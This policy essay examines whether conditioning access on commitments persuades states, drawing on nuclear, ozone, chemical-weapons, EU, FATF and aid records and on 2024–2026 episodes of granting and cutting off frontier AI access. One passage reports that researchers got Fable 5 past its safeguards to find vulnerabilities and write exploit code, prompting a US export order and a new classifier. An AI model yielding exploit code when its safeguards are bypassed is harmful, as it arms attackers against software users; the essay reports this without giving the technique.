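The threat of losing other benefits may have worked better than the record of punishments suggests. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller 2014) covers countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000 and American sanctions against those that sought nuclear weapons. Sanctions rarely stopped a programme already under way. But after Congress made the threat credible in the late 1970s, states that depended heavily on the United States no longer started programmes. Only isolated regimes, which sanctions could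 hurt least, went ahead. Someone who counted only imposed sanctions would therefore see mostly failures. The same mistake would be easy to make with AI, because the states that a supplier cuts off will tend to be those that value its models least.

Other scholars have questioned how much of this success was due to American sanctions. In *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), a discussion of Miller's later book, Julia Macdonald notes that the Nuclear Suppliers Group was restricting the market during the same years, which makes the two effects difficult to separate. Andrew Coe thinks that Miller neglects the Soviet Union, which worked with the United States to prevent proliferation on both sides. The threats Miller studies were also much broader than a threat to withhold reactors. South Korea, for example, depended on American trade and military protection, so it stood to lose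 far more than a state threatened with exclusion from an AI model. The sanctions also aimed to stop weapons programmes, so they are only indirect evidence about whether threats lead states to sign a treaty.

A threat also fails if states expect to suffer even when they comply. CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, argues that over three decades the United States has seriously damaged its credibility on this point, citing Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Libya. In 2018, for example, President Trump withdrew from the nuclear deal with Iran. In the joining decision, this loss of credibility raises p, the chance that a signatory is cut off, and so lowers selectivity.

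Competition between suppliers has made new conditions harder to impose. After the agreement with the United Arab Emirates, the Obama administration debated whether to require every new partner to give up enrichment and reprocessing, and in January 2012 it told Congress that it would not. According to World Nuclear News' *USA balances trade and proliferation concerns*, the administration reasoned that strict terms lose sales for American companies, and that a country that sells less has less power to set terms. *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* (Cleary, 2012) found that earlier American efforts to keep states from making their own fuel were also inconsistent.

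Saudi Arabia has since been the main test. According to PONARS Eurasia, an academic network, American insistence on strict limits has delayed sales there and created an opening for Russia and increasingly China. But its comparison of American and Russian agreements since 1990 shows a more complicated pattern than Russia simply undercutting American terms. Even a rival supplier has some reason to keep its customers from acquiring nuclear weapons. During the Cold War, Miller notes, the Soviet Union used fuel supplies and safeguards to control its clients' nuclear programmes.

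### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Conditions on nuclear supply work partly because inspectors can measure nuclear material and observe the facilities that use it. A power reactor takes years to build and is visible by satellite. The IAEA can weigh fuel, seal containers and compare its measurements with the operator's accounts. A large data centre is visible too, but inspectors cannot tell from outside whether the computers are answering customers' questions or training a dangerous model. States' compliance with nuclear safeguards is therefore weak evidence about whether they would comply with limits on training.

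A cut-off of nuclear fuel also takes effect more slowly than a cut-off of hosted AI access. A reactor typically runs for a year or more on the fuel inside it, and a stockpile can extend that for much longer. This gives both governments time to negotiate, or the buyer time to find another seller, as India did for Tarapur. An AI provider can end hosted access within minutes, which leaves no time for either.

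The nearest nuclear counterpart to an open-weight model, though not a close one, is probably the knowledge of how to build centrifuges that enrich uranium. When US pressure helped stop the sale of a French reprocessing plant to Pakistan, Pakistan turned to centrifuges, using designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands. Miller cites work by Scott Kemp, which found that a country with fairly modest technical skills could build centrifuges on its own and hide them. Even so, Pakistan needed years of engineering and a network of foreign suppliers, whereas a state with suitable computers can use a downloaded model the same day.

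The commitments also differ. Treaty members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, which most governments never wanted to do. AI safety commitments would apply to activities that states and companies want to continue, such as training better models and deploying them quickly. These commitments could therefore be a greater burden for many states, and access would have to compensate for that.

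Finally, the nuclear suppliers had a common interest in refusing sales. When Miller wrote, the Nuclear Suppliers Group included nearly all the countries that made reactor fuel and all five main reactor exporters. Coe argues that the United States and the Soviet Union restrained their own allies because otherwise both sides' allies would have gotten the bomb, which would have reduced each superpower's influence and given neither an advantage. The United States and China might share a similar interest in restricting models that could help a small group attack either of them. With ordinary commercial models, however, each country gains the customers that the other refuses.

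## The record of trade, finance and aid conditions

Governments have also made trade, aid and European Union membership depend on how other states behave. Many more countries have faced these conditions than have faced conditions on nuclear supply. Some states that refused the terms lost something valuable, but in other cases donors kept paying when recipients ignored the conditions.

### The Montreal Protocol's threat to outsiders

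The Montreal Protocol required its members to cut their production and use of CFCs and other ozone-depleting chemicals. Manufacturers used these chemicals in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam, and to clean circuit boards. Article 4 of the treaty restricts trade with non-members. The current wording, in UNEP's *Article 4* (UNEP is the UN Environment Programme), required members to:

- ban imports of the main CFCs and halons (gases used in fire extinguishers) from non-members from January 1990, and exports to non-members from January 1993;
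- ban imports from non-members of listed products that contain these chemicals, such as refrigerators;
- discourage exports to non-members of technology for making or using the chemicals, and refuse new subsidies for such exports;
- decide whether they could also ban goods made with the chemicals but not containing them.

A ban on goods made with ozone-depleting chemicals could have covered anything from electronics to frozen food, and exporters had to take the possibility seriously. Members of the Montreal Protocol dropped the idea in 1993 because detecting tiny traces would have cost far more than it was worth, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997).

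A non-member is exempt from the bans if the members decide that it fully complies with the treaty's limits and it has supplied data showing this. The bans therefore penalize states for refusing the limits rather than for refusing to sign. An AI agreement could make the same exception for a government that tests its models but can't get its parliament to approve a treaty.

South Korea is the clearest example of the trade threat working. Its domestic production of the chemicals rose from 36 per cent of its consumption in 1989 to 52 per cent in 1990, and it could probably have become self-sufficient. It also expected the change to cost much more than the treaty's fund for developing countries would pay. But it exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the treaty threatened its access to its main markets, the United States and Europe, which it could not replace. South Korea joined in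 1992. The proposal to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states relies on the same kind of pressure.

India and China had less to fear from a trade ban, because they had large domestic markets and could make the chemicals themselves. Both said they would join only if they received enough money. In 1990 members agreed to create the fund. They set aside $160 million for 1991 to 1993 and added $80 million to cover India and China. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person also got ten extra years to comply.

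Apart from Mexico, very few developing countries joined the Montreal Protocol before its members agreed on the fund, but many did soon afterwards. By late 1997 the protocol had 163 members, and the 24 countries still outside had only about 120 million people between them. Ratification became universal in 2009, according to the WTO's *Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer*.

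### Threat, payment or falling cost?

The import ban took effect only months before members agreed on the fund, and substitutes for CFCs were improving at the same time. In 1987 American industries argued that no affordable alternatives existed. In 1989 DuPont, the main American producer, estimated that alternatives outside the CFC family would replace 32 per cent of CFC use by 2000. In 1993 it raised that estimate to 49 per cent. Staying with CFCs was also becoming bad for business. China's refrigerator exports fell by 58 per cent between 1988 and 1991, while Chinese firms that had switched to CFC-free technology increased theirs.

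Because these factors were all present at once, the OECD considers it impossible to say how much each contributed. It thinks the fund was critical for bringing in India and China, and that once they were members, the trade rules made joining worthwhile for nearly everyone else. South Korea's case comes closest to showing the effect of the trade threat alone, because the country expected the fund to cover much less than its costs of complying. It later agreed to a request not to draw on the fund at all.

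Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003), in *Why Cooperate?*, found little evidence in the ratification data that a country was more likely to join once its main trading partners had. They also rejected free-riding as a motive for staying out. The first finding counts against the simplest version of the tipping-point story, in which the trade rules drew countries in one after another, though a government that expected its partners to join eventually might not have waited for them.

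Countries can also ratify in a wave without influencing one another, if joining becomes more attractive to all of them over time. *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation* (Wagner, 2016) models the protocol's ratification dates, allowing both for this possibility and for each country's decision to speed up or delay the others.

Members ratify each of the protocol's later amendments separately, and a country that hasn't ratified one counts as an outsider for the chemicals that amendment covers. The table shows the position in 1997.

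| Text | Year agreed | What a country outside it could no longer trade with members | Ratifications by late 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original protocol | 1987 | Main CFCs and halons, and listed products containing them | 163 |
| London Amendment | 1990 | Other CFCs, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform | 116 |
| Copenhagen Amendment | 1992 | HBFCs, a group of chemicals with no identified uses | 72 |

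A country that stayed outside the Copenhagen Amendment lost nothing it wanted, and fewer than half of the Montreal Protocol's members had ratified the amendment. This would fit the view that the threat of trade restrictions influenced ratification. But governments had also had less time to ratify the later texts, so the pattern is only suggestive.

The trade bans penalised outsiders but did little about members that broke the rules. When Russia, Latvia and Lithuania missed their targets, the other members mainly recommended financial help. In 1997 they rejected a proposal to ban trade in the chemicals with members that failed to set up a licensing system. Even so, world production and consumption of CFCs and halons had fallen by about 60 per cent by 1993. Cheap substitutes and the fund probably explain much of the compliance, even if the trade threat helped persuade states to join.

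Trade terms may still have affected members' behaviour. *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover* finds that countries that signed new regional trade agreements used more ozone-depleting chemicals relative to their Montreal targets. It also finds that agreements with provisions to control these chemicals offset the increase.

Some countries quickly built more capacity to make the chemicals so they could claim more compensation. A fund that paid states to give up risky AI training could similarly encourage them to build data centres first.

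### Trade in listed chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997, also restricts trade with countries that haven't joined. It sorts chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains weapons agents such as sarin, which few businesses have any use for. Schedule 2 contains chemicals with some industrial uses, and Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in large quantities.

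The United States, a treaty member, applies these rules through its own regulations. BIS's *§ 742.18 Chemical Weapons Convention*, part of the US export regulations, prohibits exports of Schedule 1 chemicals to non-members. CustomsMobile's *Prohibition on exports and imports of Schedule 2 chemicals* reproduces a rule that, with some exceptions, allows imports and exports of Schedule 2 chemicals only between treaty members. Losing access to Schedule 1 chemicals such as sarin does almost no harm to a country's industry, so any economic pressure to join must come mainly from Schedules 2 and 3.

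There is little direct evidence that the Chemical Weapons Convention's limits on trade with non-members led states to join. The treaty was due to take effect 180 days after the 65th ratification, and another 22 countries ratified during those 180 days. Some may have joined to avoid the trade restrictions, but early members also got a say in setting up the new inspection body. In the United States, chemical companies urged the Senate to approve the treaty partly to protect their exports. The US government had helped negotiate the treaty and was already destroying its chemical weapons, so the trade rules did not change its position, though they may have helped it win the Senate vote.

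By July 2024, 193 states had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. Egypt, Israel and North Korea had not, and all three have security reasons for staying out that probably matter much more to them than the chemical trade. As with the nuclear treaty, the states that have not joined include those whose membership would matter most.

### States that would have complied anyway

Many trade agreements mention human rights, but only some allow a partner to withdraw trade benefits from a government that abuses them. In *Trading Human Rights* (2005), Hafner-Burton calls provisions with this link to trade benefits hard standards and those without it soft standards. She compared 177 states between 1972 and 2002 and found that agreements with hard standards were often associated with less repression, while soft standards and human rights treaties made no systematic difference. This resembles the contrast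 between conditional access to AI and a declaration with nothing attached.

Individual cases are harder to interpret. ECDPM's *Trade and Development Agreements for Human Rights?* describes Mauritania, which set up a government body to address slavery. In 1999 President Bill Clinton announced that Mauritania would get lower American tariffs, and it soon joined a UN treaty against the worst forms of child labour. But Mauritania had also recognised Israel and broken off relations with Iraq, so the United States had other reasons to reward it.

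Hafner-Burton's statistical result could also arise if the clauses change nothing, because a government that intends to go on abusing its citizens may refuse to sign a hard standard that might cost it trade. Suppose that 40 of 100 states will respect human rights whatever they sign, and 60 will not. If 36 of the 40 accept a hard standard but only 4 of the 60 do, 90 per cent of the states under the standard will respect human rights, compared with about 7 per cent of the rest, even though the standard has changed no state's behaviour.

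Spilker and Böhmelt (2013), in *The impact of preferential trade agreements on governmental repression revisited*, tried to correct for this selection effect. They collected new data on trade agreements up to 2009 and used matching, a technique that compares states under an agreement with similar states outside it. They found that, after this correction, the agreements were unlikely to have affected human rights. This seriously challenges Hafner-Burton's finding but does not settle the question, because matching can only use characteristics that researchers have recorded, and these do not include a government's private intentions.

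Selection can also make conditions look worse than they are. Lenders often attach conditions to loans for countries already in crisis, and those countries might do badly even if the conditions helped.

The first states to accept conditions on AI access would probably be those that already wanted models tested, so comparing them with non-signatories would overstate the effect of access. Following the same states before and after a supplier changed its terms would be more informative, especially if the supplier's reasons were unrelated to those states' safety policies.

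### Joining the European Union

After the fall of communism, countries in Central and Eastern Europe had to adopt nearly 80,000 pages of EU rules before they could join, including some that were expensive or unpopular. In *Governance by Conditionality*, Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier (2004) drew on case studies across many countries and policy areas to find out why governments adopted them. The best explanation was external incentives, in which a government adopts a rule if the EU's reward outweighs the drawbacks at home. This explained adoption better than the EU persuading governments that its rules were right, or governments copying the rules because their own policies were failing.

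In the external incentives model, selective admission is credible only if an applicant believes both that the EU will exclude it if it refuses the conditions and that the EU will admit it if it complies. The EU acted on the threat of exclusion in 1997, when it left Slovakia out of the first round of membership talks because of the Slovak government's undemocratic record. After voters replaced that government the following year, talks began, and Slovakia joined in 2004 with seven other formerly communist countries.

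Case studies like these can trace how a decision was made, but they can't fully separate the EU's influence from other changes at the time. All the applicants wanted membership, and many of their voters wanted democracy and closer ties with the West regardless of what the EU required. But support for democracy poorly explains why the applicants adopted thousands of technical rules on subjects such as food labelling.

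Membership is also a reward that the EU can hardly take back. In a later reassessment, Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier recalled expecting governments to stop applying EU rules, or even reverse them, after their countries joined. Levitz and Pop-Eleches looked for such a reversal in *Why No Backsliding?*, using statistics, expert interviews and opinion surveys. They found at most a slowdown in political reform.

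After their study, Viktor Orbán's government, which took office in 2010, weakened the independence of Hungary's courts and media. The EU can suspend a member's voting rights for serious breaches of EU values, but only if all the other members first agree that a breach exists. Hungary's case suggests that a state can behave well for years after the incentive ends and then stop after a change of government.

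### Blacklists and banks

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. It publishes lists of countries that fall short, commonly known as the blacklist and, for less serious cases, the grey list. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, argues that the lists work because banks and investors treat a listing as a sign of risk and may restrict a country's access to capital, which gives its government a reason to change its laws.

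If this is right, a penalty can work without any government carrying out a threat, as long as private companies act on the information. An independent body could similarly publish a list of states that fail to protect AI models from theft. Developers might then refuse to offer their most dangerous models in those states because they worry about their own liability and reputation.

The evidence for the market explanation is disputed. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021) report results that cast doubt on it, and say that earlier studies do too, in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, a conference paper they described as work in progress. The lists might still change laws in some other way, such as by embarrassing governments in front of their peers. The difference matters for AI because market pressure depends on companies turning away paying customers, whereas governments can be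 embarrassed without anyone withdrawing access.

FATF also lists countries because their rules are weak, so a listed country has more room to improve than others and may already have been planning new laws. In a simple comparison of listed and unlisted countries, those laws could look like an effect of the listing.

### Laws that nobody applies

Laws are much easier to change than behaviour, and much easier for outsiders to observe. Researchers and international bodies therefore often count laws, which can make conditions look more successful than they are. FATF now assesses separately whether a country has the right rules and whether those rules work in practice. According to Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier, countries in Central and Eastern Europe often adopted EU rules only superficially during the accession process.

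Sometimes states do not even pass the laws that a treaty requires. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have to pass laws that put it into effect, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty, tracks their progress. OPCW (2019) found that 122 members, or 63 per cent, had laws covering all the initial measures in July 2018. Six years later, and 27 years after the treaty took effect, the total had risen by only six members, to 66 per cent, according to OPCW (2024). Another 19 per cent had laws covering some of the measures, and 15 per cent had none.

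These gaps may also weaken the treaty's penalty for outsiders. In 2024 only 70 per cent of members had complete legislation on reporting transfers of Schedule 1 chemicals, and 68 per cent had it for Schedule 2. A member that does not require companies to report such transfers will find it harder to know whether its companies are selling to non-members. Trading rights also depend only on membership, so a state can keep them without passing the laws the treaty requires.

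The earlier joining example shows why a supplier might be satisfied too easily. In that example, the access gap was 3 and the commitments placed a burden of 2 on the state. Suppose the supplier checks only whether the state has passed a law, which is a burden of 0.3, and the state never applies the law and so gains nothing in safety. A selectivity of one in ten is then enough to get the law passed. The supplier could announce that dozens of states had joined, even though none had tested a model.

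Suppliers can reduce this problem by asking for things that are hard to fake. For example, they could ask to see incident reports instead of a law requiring them, or plant a test incident and see whether anyone reports it. But such checks take more work and give inspectors more influence over a country's affairs, which makes joining more burdensome.

### Aid that donors kept paying

In the 1980s and 1990s, the World Bank and other lenders offered poor countries loans in return for economic reforms, such as smaller budget deficits and fewer trade barriers. Dollar and Svensson, in *What Explains the Success or Failure of Structural Adjustment Programmes?* (2000), studied 220 of these programmes and found that success or failure depended mainly on political conditions inside the recipient country.

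Dollar and Svensson found no relationship between any of their measures of lenders' effort and a programme's success once they allowed for effort being partly a response to the programme's prospects. Several of the measures were correlated with success before this adjustment, but lenders may put more work into programmes that already look promising, or rush to rescue ones that are failing.

This is the expected result of the joining decision when a condition is not enforced. If a recipient expects the money whether or not it reforms, selectivity is close to zero, and only governments that want the reforms for their own reasons carry them out. The study does not show that conditions would fail if lenders enforced them, because a lender can make more effort without making a believable threat to stop paying. Some of the reforms were also so unpopular that a government might have refused them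 even if it believed the threat.

Lenders often made repeated loans to the same countries. Easterly (2005), in *What did structural adjustment adjust?*, looked at the 20 countries that received the most adjustment loans between 1980 and 1999. None achieved both reasonable growth and control of all the main policy distortions, such as high inflation. A country's first loan may only reflect that it is in trouble, but after many loans with similar conditions, its government has good reason to expect another loan even if it doesn't meet the conditions.

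Villanger (2003) lists several studies that found conditionality ineffective, and asks why recipients that depend on aid would defy a donor's threat to cut it off. Part of the answer is that the donor has an incentive to pay anyway. An aid agency has a budget to spend, and officials who withhold money may have nothing to show for the year. Svensson (2006), in *The institutional economics of foreign aid*, adds that the taxpayers who finance aid and the people it is meant to help live in different countries. Voters therefore get little feedback about results, and nobody is really accountable for them.

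*Why conditional aid does not work* (Svensson, 2003) suggested promising a fixed sum to a group of countries and dividing it according to how well each one performed. The donor could then withhold money from one country and still spend its whole budget by paying more to another. An AI supplier with limited computing power might similarly reserve a fixed amount of it for early access to a new model and give larger shares to states with better safety records. Reducing one state's share would not lower the supplier's revenue if other states bought the computing power this freed. The scheme would work less well for a model that the supplier could offer to everyone at once, since there would be nothing to reallocate.

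### What the successful cases had in common

Conditions seem to have had a clearer influence on South Korea's decision to join the Montreal Protocol and on reforms in countries applying to the EU than on recipients of aid. South Korea could not replace its American and European electronics customers, and the EU applicants had no comparable union to join instead. India and China, which could do without trade in CFCs, wanted payment to join the protocol.

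Carrying out the threat also did relatively little harm to the side that made it. The EU could make a small applicant wait without losing much itself, and the Montreal Protocol's members already wanted to keep production from moving abroad. By contrast, an aid agency that stopped a loan often created a problem for itself.

States that met the terms could expect to benefit. The EU admitted countries that completed the accession process, and the Montreal Protocol exempted even non-members from its trade restrictions if they complied. Both also made compliance easier, the Protocol by giving developing countries money and ten extra years, and the EU by paying for some of its applicants' preparations. In the aid programmes, money without a credible condition had much less effect.

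Finally, the countries setting the conditions acted together. A South Korean exporter excluded from the United States could not rely on Europe to take its goods, since European countries had joined the same treaty. Countries applying to join the EU could not negotiate better terms with France than with Germany, because every existing member had to approve each new member.

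## What happened when access to AI was granted or cut off, 2024 to 2026

Governments and companies have granted and cut off access to advanced AI several times since 2024, but no supplier state is known to have offered a foreign government a frontier model in return for a safety commitment. Suppliers mostly asked recipients to keep technology away from China or to secure their own systems. These episodes mainly show how suppliers treat friendly states, which affects whether those states would believe a future offer or threat.

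| Episode | Access at stake | What the other side had to do | Response | Link to safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and G42, April 2024 | Investment and cloud computing for an Abu Dhabi company | Give security assurances and remove Chinese equipment | G42 agreed | Slight; mostly about diversion |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Advanced chips and model weights | Get licences and stay within national quotas | None needed, because the rule never took effect in practice | Slight; mostly about diversion |
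| Mythos Preview, 2 June 2026 | A model that finds software flaws | Meet security standards, organisation by organisation | About 150 organisations in line to join | Yes, but governments promised nothing |
| US order, 12 to 30 June 2026 | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Anthropic needed a licence for any foreign user | Allies asked for exemptions and talked about independence | Yes, but the developer made the changes |
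| British testing, reported in October 2026 | Models before their release | No condition reported | The US reportedly dropped the restriction | Yes; the access was for safety tests |
| San Francisco Declaration, 15 November 2026 | Cooperation on AI supply chains | Help to protect sensitive technology | Ten states signed | Slight |
| US chip rule, 16 November 2026 | Chips and rented computing power | Get licences | Too early to tell | Slight; mostly about diversion |
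| EU AI Act | The European market | Developers must document models and allow evaluations | Still developing | Yes; the recipient sets the terms |

### Chips and computing power

The early conditions concerned hardware. In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, under a binding agreement that gave the American and Emirati governments assurances about security and responsible use. G42 had also agreed to remove Chinese equipment. A company in a recipient state accepted demanding terms in exchange for American technology, but the main purpose of those terms was to keep the technology out of Chinese hands.

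The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have let 18 allies receive advanced chips without a licence and set national quotas for most other countries, according to Orrick's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items and AI Model Weights* (2025). The Biden administration offered to double the quota of any government that aligned its export controls and technology security with American policy. The United States has not since come as close to trading access for a government's commitments, though these commitments were again mainly about preventing diversion.

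The Commerce Department announced the rule's rescission in May 2025 but did not formally complete it until November 2026. It never enforced the rule, so no government had to decide whether a bigger quota was worth the commitments. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says that the department rescinded the rule in May 2025, while Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a policy of not enforcing it.

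In July 2025 President Trump ordered a programme to promote exports of complete packages of American chips, models and software. Exporters had to follow American export controls, but the order did not require safety commitments from the buyers' governments. The Commerce Department's rule of 16 November 2026 was more restrictive. It limited the computing power that Chinese entities can rent abroad and extended chip licensing to five more countries.

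### How Mythos reached Europe

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to about 50 organisations in April 2026, is unusually good at finding security holes. European governments worried that attackers would soon have similar tools while European banks and power companies had no way to prepare. In May, according to Tech Brew's *AI access becomes diplomatic currency*, OpenAI gave European partners access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, its own model for vetted defenders. A European Commission spokesperson said talks with Anthropic were "not yet at the same stage". Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos, but apparently no EU government or company had access.

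On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was extending access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company chose organisations whose software would cause enormous damage if attackers broke into it, and estimates that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The announcement did not name the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, but a day earlier Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) had reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that ENISA would be the first EU agency to get the model. CPO Magazine also lists ENISA among the additions.

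Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use Mythos Preview. These requirements served safety, because an attacker who got into a careless user's account could use the model against others. But a water company had to meet them regardless of its government's safety commitments, so for states the access was unconditional.

Anthropic also expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. If it was right, the access gap for finding security holes was large in June 2026 but would shrink within a year. Few governments could negotiate, sign and ratify a treaty in that time. So a supplier would have to offer access to later models too, or ask for something a government could do quickly.

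### What the June order required

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few trusted partners. Three days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to both.

A letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to apply for a licence to give foreigners access, and threatened civil and criminal penalties if it gave access without one. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report, quotes the instruction: "Until further notice, you must submit an application for an individually-validated license". Many accounts describe this as a ban. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) calls it a directive to suspend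 all access by any foreign national, and RUSI attributes almost the same words to the letter.

The distinction hardly mattered to users on 12 June, because Anthropic had no licences and the order took effect immediately. It became important later because a licence requirement lets a government readmit chosen users without changing the rule for everyone else. The order was also slightly narrower than "any foreign national" suggests, since the export regulations exclude lawful US residents from the definition, as Harvard Law Review points out. The definition does include foreign companies, and the order covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

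Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Restricting access by state would be easier than restricting it by nationality, since providers already block whole countries. Such a scheme would still need a way to handle citizens of non-signatory states who live in signatory states, and companies with offices in both.

The order left Europe with some of the access it had just gained. The letter named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic said access to its other models would continue. ENISA and the other new partners had been promised Mythos Preview, an earlier model, so the order should not have affected that offer.

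### Why the government acted

In his letter, Lutnick did not explain the specific danger, but he cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown. One lets the department set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a foreign military-intelligence service. The second applies to particular countries, including China and Russia, but the order applied to foreigners from every country.

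The immediate cause was a safety problem. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports the administration's account that Amazon raised its concerns and Anthropic failed to respond seriously.

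Anthropic disputes how dangerous the finding was. When it repeated the test, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could also produce the demonstration. If these results are right, the order kept foreigners from a capability they could get elsewhere, at least for this one technique. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a strong commercial interest in the result. The government may also have worried about what else the technique could unlock, though it published no evidence of this.

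### What ended the order

On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He wrote that Anthropic had made significant progress and had committed to work with the government on standards and releases. The controls on both models ended on 30 June, after 18 days. Lutnick wrote that day that a licence was "no longer required", according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

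By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, an automated filter that checks requests and answers. It says that the filter blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocks more harmless programming requests. In the same announcement Anthropic promised to:

- give government evaluators early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards;
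- investigate serious jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) quickly and tell the government about them;
- provide staff and computing power for joint research;
- help to develop a voluntary security standard for the industry.

These safety commitments accompanied the return of foreign access. Some described work Anthropic was already doing, so the order does not explain all of them. The new classifier is better evidence that the order had an effect, because Anthropic built it in response to the report that prompted the order, even though it considered the original problem minor.

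But how quickly Anthropic responded is a poor guide to how a foreign government would respond. Anthropic, the party that had to change, was a company in the supplier state. It had lost all sales of its two newest models, at home and abroad, and the government that could restore them was also its regulator. A recipient state that loses one company's models can often buy another's, and its voters may dislike taking instructions from Washington.

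Foreign users regained access without any promises from their governments, but the US government kept some influence over Mythos 5. On the day the controls ended, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government to extend the model to its international partners. A supplier state can evidently affect who receives a restricted model even without a formal export control.

### Whether it could happen again

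The government might struggle to defend a similar order in court. Export law covers the "release" of technology to a foreigner, even inside the United States. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Commerce Department's export bureau advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Someone using Fable 5 receives the model's answers but not its weights or code.

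The Harvard Law Review essay predicts that the department will argue that access still amounts to release, because a rival can train its own model on huge numbers of the chatbot's answers, which is called distillation. The essay compares access to giving a foreigner in the United States a compiled program, the version that a computer runs. An engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from the program, with difficulty, yet the regulations do not treat handing it over as this kind of export. It is hard to see why a chatbot's answers should be treated differently because they could be used for distillation.

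On 23 June, an American customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, called the order a significant new use of export powers and questioned the department about it. Congress is considering a bill that would explicitly let the department regulate remote access. The bill would be unnecessary if the department's existing power were clear. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

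This legal uncertainty matters because conditional access requires a supplier state to be able to order its companies to exclude a non-signatory. If courts ruled that it could not, the threat of exclusion would depend on the companies' cooperation. But the order's speed is at least as worrying for a state deciding whether to sign. One official could cut off every ally in an evening, and nothing in the episode suggests that signing a safety agreement would have protected any of them. In the joining decision, this raises p, the chance that a signatory loses access anyway.

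### The search for trusted partners

G7 leaders met in Evian, France, three days after the order. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) cites three diplomatic sources who said delegates talked, mainly with Lutnick on the sidelines of the opening dinner, about exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the restriction. A source quoted in Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* said the partners could be countries or companies. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that President Emmanuel Macron also discussed options with the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI and planned to press for European access.

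RUSI, by contrast, says that the leaders did not discuss the order and that their meeting with the AI companies was inconclusive. The accounts may describe different conversations, since Reuters' sources said the talks with Lutnick took place at the dinner. According to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, the leaders used their joint statement to ask finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and labour markets. The statement did not settle who would get the models.

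The first trusted partners were American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick exempted them and their foreign employees but reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On the same day, OpenAI released its next models first to a small group of partners at the government's request. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) identifies the release as GPT-5.6. OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step.

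A government might do a great deal to get on such a list, but only if it knew how to qualify. With no stated criteria, governments could ask for a place or appeal to their alliance with the United States, but they could not earn one by requiring safety tests at home. A place on the list is also worth less if the supplier can remove a partner at any time, for any reason.

### How other governments responded

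European politicians treated the order as proof that Europe depended too heavily on the United States. CEPA, a think tank that studies transatlantic relations, quotes the European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier as saying that the order "further underlines Europe's need for technological sovereignty". Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament who once worked for Meta, wanted Europe to reserve its data and market for European technology and build its own frontier AI.

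The race models would predict this reaction when access looks unreliable. But the EU had announced its plan to rely less on American cloud services, chips and AI just before the order, so the order cannot have caused it. RUSI also mentions a British industry group, including BAE Systems, that plans to design a "fully sovereign frontier AI model". Such announcements cost little compared with training a model. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, doubt that more than a handful of states could fully replace foreign systems, but they think the order demonstrated a risk of dependence that had been theoretical. Businesses and government users in allied countries had lost the models without warning or contractual remedy.

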